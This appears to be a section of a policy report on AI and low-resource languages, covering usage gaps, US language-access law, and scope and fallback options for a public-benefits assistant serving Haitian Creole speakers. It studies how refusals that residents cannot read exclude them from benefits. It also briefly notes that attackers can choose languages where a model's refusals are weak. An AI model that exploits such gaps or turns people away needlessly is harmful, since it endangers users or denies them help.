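The best-measured effect is lower use of AI. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) uses Microsoft's estimates of the share of working-age people who use AI in 147 countries. In 2025, the share was 9.9 per cent in countries whose main language has little digital text and 21.3 per cent elsewhere. Much of that gap has causes other than language. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics for using AI, such as electricity and an internet connection.

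After adjusting for income, electricity, internet access and age, Misra and colleagues put the gap in use due to language at 2.1 percentage points. Their model predicts that use in these countries would rise from about 10 to about 12 per cent without the language barrier, an increase of roughly a fifth. The 95 per cent interval for that increase runs from 4 to 38 per cent, and two of the four statistical methods gave intervals that include zero. The country labels are also crude, with Benin counted as a high-resource country, presumably because its official language is French. Such mistakes would tend to hide part of the gap, and other ways of classifying countries gave similar or larger estimates. The evidence therefore favours a real effect, but its size is uncertain.

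People can use AI less without losing access to a public service, and the claim that they lose access rests mostly on argument rather than data. Mbaye and colleagues argue that unequal language support affects whether people can get reliable information and challenge official decisions. The agency could measure loss of access directly by comparing how many applicants in each language group meet their deadlines before and after the launch.

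The claim that excluded people move to products with fewer safeguards is also only an argument, though a plausible one. A resident whom the assistant turns away may paste the agency's letter into a free chatbot that has neither the agency's leaflets nor its guard model. Daepp and Slaughter studied a single product, so their evidence that people switch to English can't show who left that product. They warn that unequal safety across languages could cause unequal harm as more people gain access, but they didn't measure that harm.

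The last harm is a cycle in which nobody can use AI in a language, so there is no data or testing from its speakers, and AI stays unusable in that language. Researchers have measured the resulting gap between languages better than its cause. Occhini and colleagues examined annual snapshots of Hugging Face from 2020 to 2025 and found that English gained up to 50,000 models in a year, while the languages at the bottom gained about four. The Gini coefficient, which approaches 1 when one language has nearly everything, was 0.91 overall and 0.97 for models and data sets in only one language.

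Ortiz Suarez and colleagues describe one link in the cycle. Developers collect web text with language detectors, so a language that the detectors miss gets less training data, and later models handle it worse. A product that rejects Haitian Creole could add another link, because its developer gets no Haitian Creole conversations to base realistic tests on. Nobody has shown how much either link contributes. Misra and colleagues found no significant change in the gap in use between 2024 and 2025, so the cycle isn't clearly widening it, though one year is a short time to judge.

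### Whether the agency may turn people away

In the United States, Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by national origin in programmes that receive federal money, which probably include the agency's food aid. For 25 years, federal guidance applied this ban to language access. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Language-Access Requirements for Federally Funded Programs and Federal Agencies* describes a 2000 executive order and Justice Department guidelines under which recipients of federal money had to take "reasonable steps to ensure meaningful access" for people with limited English.

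The federal government has since withdrawn much of that guidance. On 1 March 2025, Executive Order 14224 made English the official language and revoked the 2000 order (Justice Department notice, Federal Register, 2025). The Justice Department rescinded its own guidance that April and issued new guidance in July (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *President Trump and DOJ Recommended Agencies Narrow Language Access Resources*, 2025). In the July document, the department urged cuts to "non-essential" language services and supported AI translation (Slator, *US DOJ Urges Cuts to ‘Non-Essential Language Services’*). The rate of serious errors for Haitian Creole in the hospital translation test is a reason to question that support.

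Other departments followed in 2026. On 14 July, Homeland Security withdrew its guidance for organisations it funds, according to *DHS Notice of Rescission of 2011 Limited English Proficiency Guidance* (2026) from AILA, an association of immigration lawyers. The Labor Department went further and rescinded parts of its Title VI regulations, effective 2 July, according to *DHS rescinded its Title VI language access guidance*, a blog post by the language-services company Dynamic Language.

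None of this repeals Title VI, but people disagree about how much it still requires. The Washington Examiner reports the Justice Department's view that the Supreme Court's 2001 decision in *Alexander v. Sandoval* limits Title VI to intentional discrimination. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision more narrowly, saying that it stopped private plaintiffs from suing over policies that merely have unequal effects but didn't decide whether agencies' own rules against such policies are valid. An English and Spanish scope chosen because of test evidence would be hard to challenge as intentional discrimination, but easier to challenge under those agency rules if they survive.

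The Migration Policy Institute's *Shifting Priorities* notes that the 2025 order doesn't directly affect state and local duties, which could become more important as federal efforts shrink. The agency therefore has to check state and county law and the rules of each benefit programme. If any of these requires service in Haitian Creole, the agency can still leave the language out of the assistant's scope, but it must provide the service another way.

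### Three views of a narrow scope

Supporters of an honest narrow scope argue that it does less harm than an untested broad claim. A resident who gets a fluent but wrong answer about a rent deadline has no reason to doubt it, whereas one who is referred elsewhere knows to keep looking. Occhini and colleagues use the term "representation washing" for systems that inflate coverage figures by nominally including many languages but serving them badly. A frank list of gaps shows funders where to spend. However, even an honest scope can leave speakers of excluded languages without help.

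Others hold that exclusion is itself a harm that the safety case must count. Their best argument is that launching the assistant can make excluded people worse off than before. Suppose the agency uses the savings to cut its telephone staff. English speakers get instant answers while Haitian Creole speakers wait longer, yet a safety case that counts only harmful answers would show an improvement.

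The agency could make a separate claim with its own limit, for example that no language group waits longer or misses more deadlines than it did before the launch. This would make it harder for a developer to trade one harm against another, such as by excusing a few forged documents because queues are shorter. It would also limit the developer's responsibility, which can't extend to every need its product doesn't meet.

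The third view is that every language should have a minimum level of safety before a few get full support. Gates let some messages through and attackers can pick any language, so weak refusals in a neglected language endanger everyone, not just its speakers. The Frontier Model Forum includes a safety floor in its coverage tiers but doesn't say the floor should come first.

Proving that a model meets such a floor would be expensive. Testing 30 prompts in each of 7,000 languages would produce 210,000 responses, which would take 7,000 hours to grade at two minutes each. Even if the model refused every prompt, its failure rate in any one language could still be as high as about 10 per cent. For the gravest risks, the Forum wants graders who have both native fluency and expertise in the weapon or attack concerned, and many languages may have no such person. A model could also meet a floor on harmful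 answers by refusing everything, so the floor has to include a way to get help.

The benefits assistant gives a rough test of all three, using invented figures. Suppose it receives 10,000 ordinary enquiries and 20 harmful requests in Haitian Creole each year. Residents lose a benefit after 4 per cent of untested answers, 10 per cent of refusals they can't read, 2 per cent of delayed answers from a caseworker, and 1 per cent of answers from the checked menu. The gate wrongly accepts 10 per cent of messages. The menu settles 60 per cent of the enquiries that the gate turns away, and a caseworker needs six minutes for each of the others.

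| Policy for Haitian Creole | Residents who lose a benefit | Harmful requests that reach the assistant | Caseworker hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant answers everything | 400 | 20 | 0 |
| Gate, then a refusal in English | 940 | 2 | 0 |
| Gate, then a caseworker | 220 | 2 | 900 |
| Gate, then the menu, then a caseworker | 166 | 2 | 360 |

The second and third rows have the same scope and gate, so they would rate equally in a safety case that counted only harmful requests. But 720 more residents go without a benefit when the refusal is in English, which supports counting exclusion too. The honest scope does well only with a working fallback. The menu, which acts as a modest floor, does best and also saves 540 hours of caseworkers' time.

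The comparison between the first two rows depends on how often untested answers cause residents to miss a benefit, which nobody knows. If the rate is above 10 per cent instead of 4, refusing in English is the less harmful of the two. The caseworker is the better choice whenever the rate is above 2 per cent. The severity of misuse also matters. If the 20 requests sought help with a biological weapon, missed benefits could hardly justify answering them, and the case for a strict narrow scope would be much stronger than it is for a leaflet assistant.

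### Remedies and their results so far

Community data collection has produced some of the clearest results. Ortiz Suarez and colleagues built CommonLID with grassroots language-technology groups, holding online annotation events and offering authorship of the paper to anyone who labelled at least 100 documents. More than 80 people took part, and five labelled over 2,000 documents each. The data set exposed detector errors that cleaner tests had missed. However, 31 of its 109 languages have fewer than 100 lines, and only about 13 per cent of the collected lines had a second annotator. Authorship appeals mainly to researchers, so an agency that wants help from local Haitian Creole speakers should expect to pay them.

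Native speakers can also find harms that translated tests miss. In a Singapore-led exercise that the Forum describes, more than 350 participants from nine Asian countries drew over 1,000 stereotyped answers from models in regional languages. That exercise tested bias, but Azime and colleagues studied refusals, which is closer to what a safety case needs. They used their speaker-checked African data to train software that recognises refusals, and it scored 43.9 per cent better on average than existing detectors. Training models on the same data also improved the models' safety substantially. These are benchmark results, and it is still unknown whether they lead to safer products in use.

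The evidence for public funding is indirect. Finnish and several Saami languages have far more models than their numbers of speakers would predict, which Occhini and colleagues attribute to the European Union's support for minority languages. Latin and Old English also have unexpectedly many, so academic prestige, as well as need, can influence which languages get models. Occhini and colleagues built an index, EQUATE, to help direct money better. It combines 29 measures of a language's existing AI resources, its speakers' digital infrastructure and their economic conditions. The index can identify communities ready for more investment, but it is too new to have shown results.

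The broadest promise from industry is the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments of February 2026, signed by Google, OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Microsoft and Indian developers including Sarvam and BharatGen. According to The Indian Express' *At India AI Summit, tech cos pledge to evaluate AI*, signatories will evaluate multilingual capabilities on "a subset of languages and cultural contexts", and may themselves choose the tools, benchmarks and AI systems. They will also work with local organisations on tests for under-represented languages. The commitment concerns capabilities, so a company could meet it by measuring how well a model answers questions in Hindi without checking which harmful requests it refuses.

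In *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All*, Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues (2026) call the commitments a massive step forward but warn that they are non-binding and could become a box-checking exercise. They want independent evaluators, detailed results published regularly, and tests that local experts help design. A translated Western health test, for example, may barely mention tuberculosis, which is common in India.

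The only deadline in the commitments is for statistics on how people use AI, which signatories promised to publish by the next summit. Partnership on AI's *Building Momentum from Delhi to Geneva* places that summit in Geneva in 2027. The multilingual commitment has no deadline for language testing, and no signatory appears to have published results under it yet.
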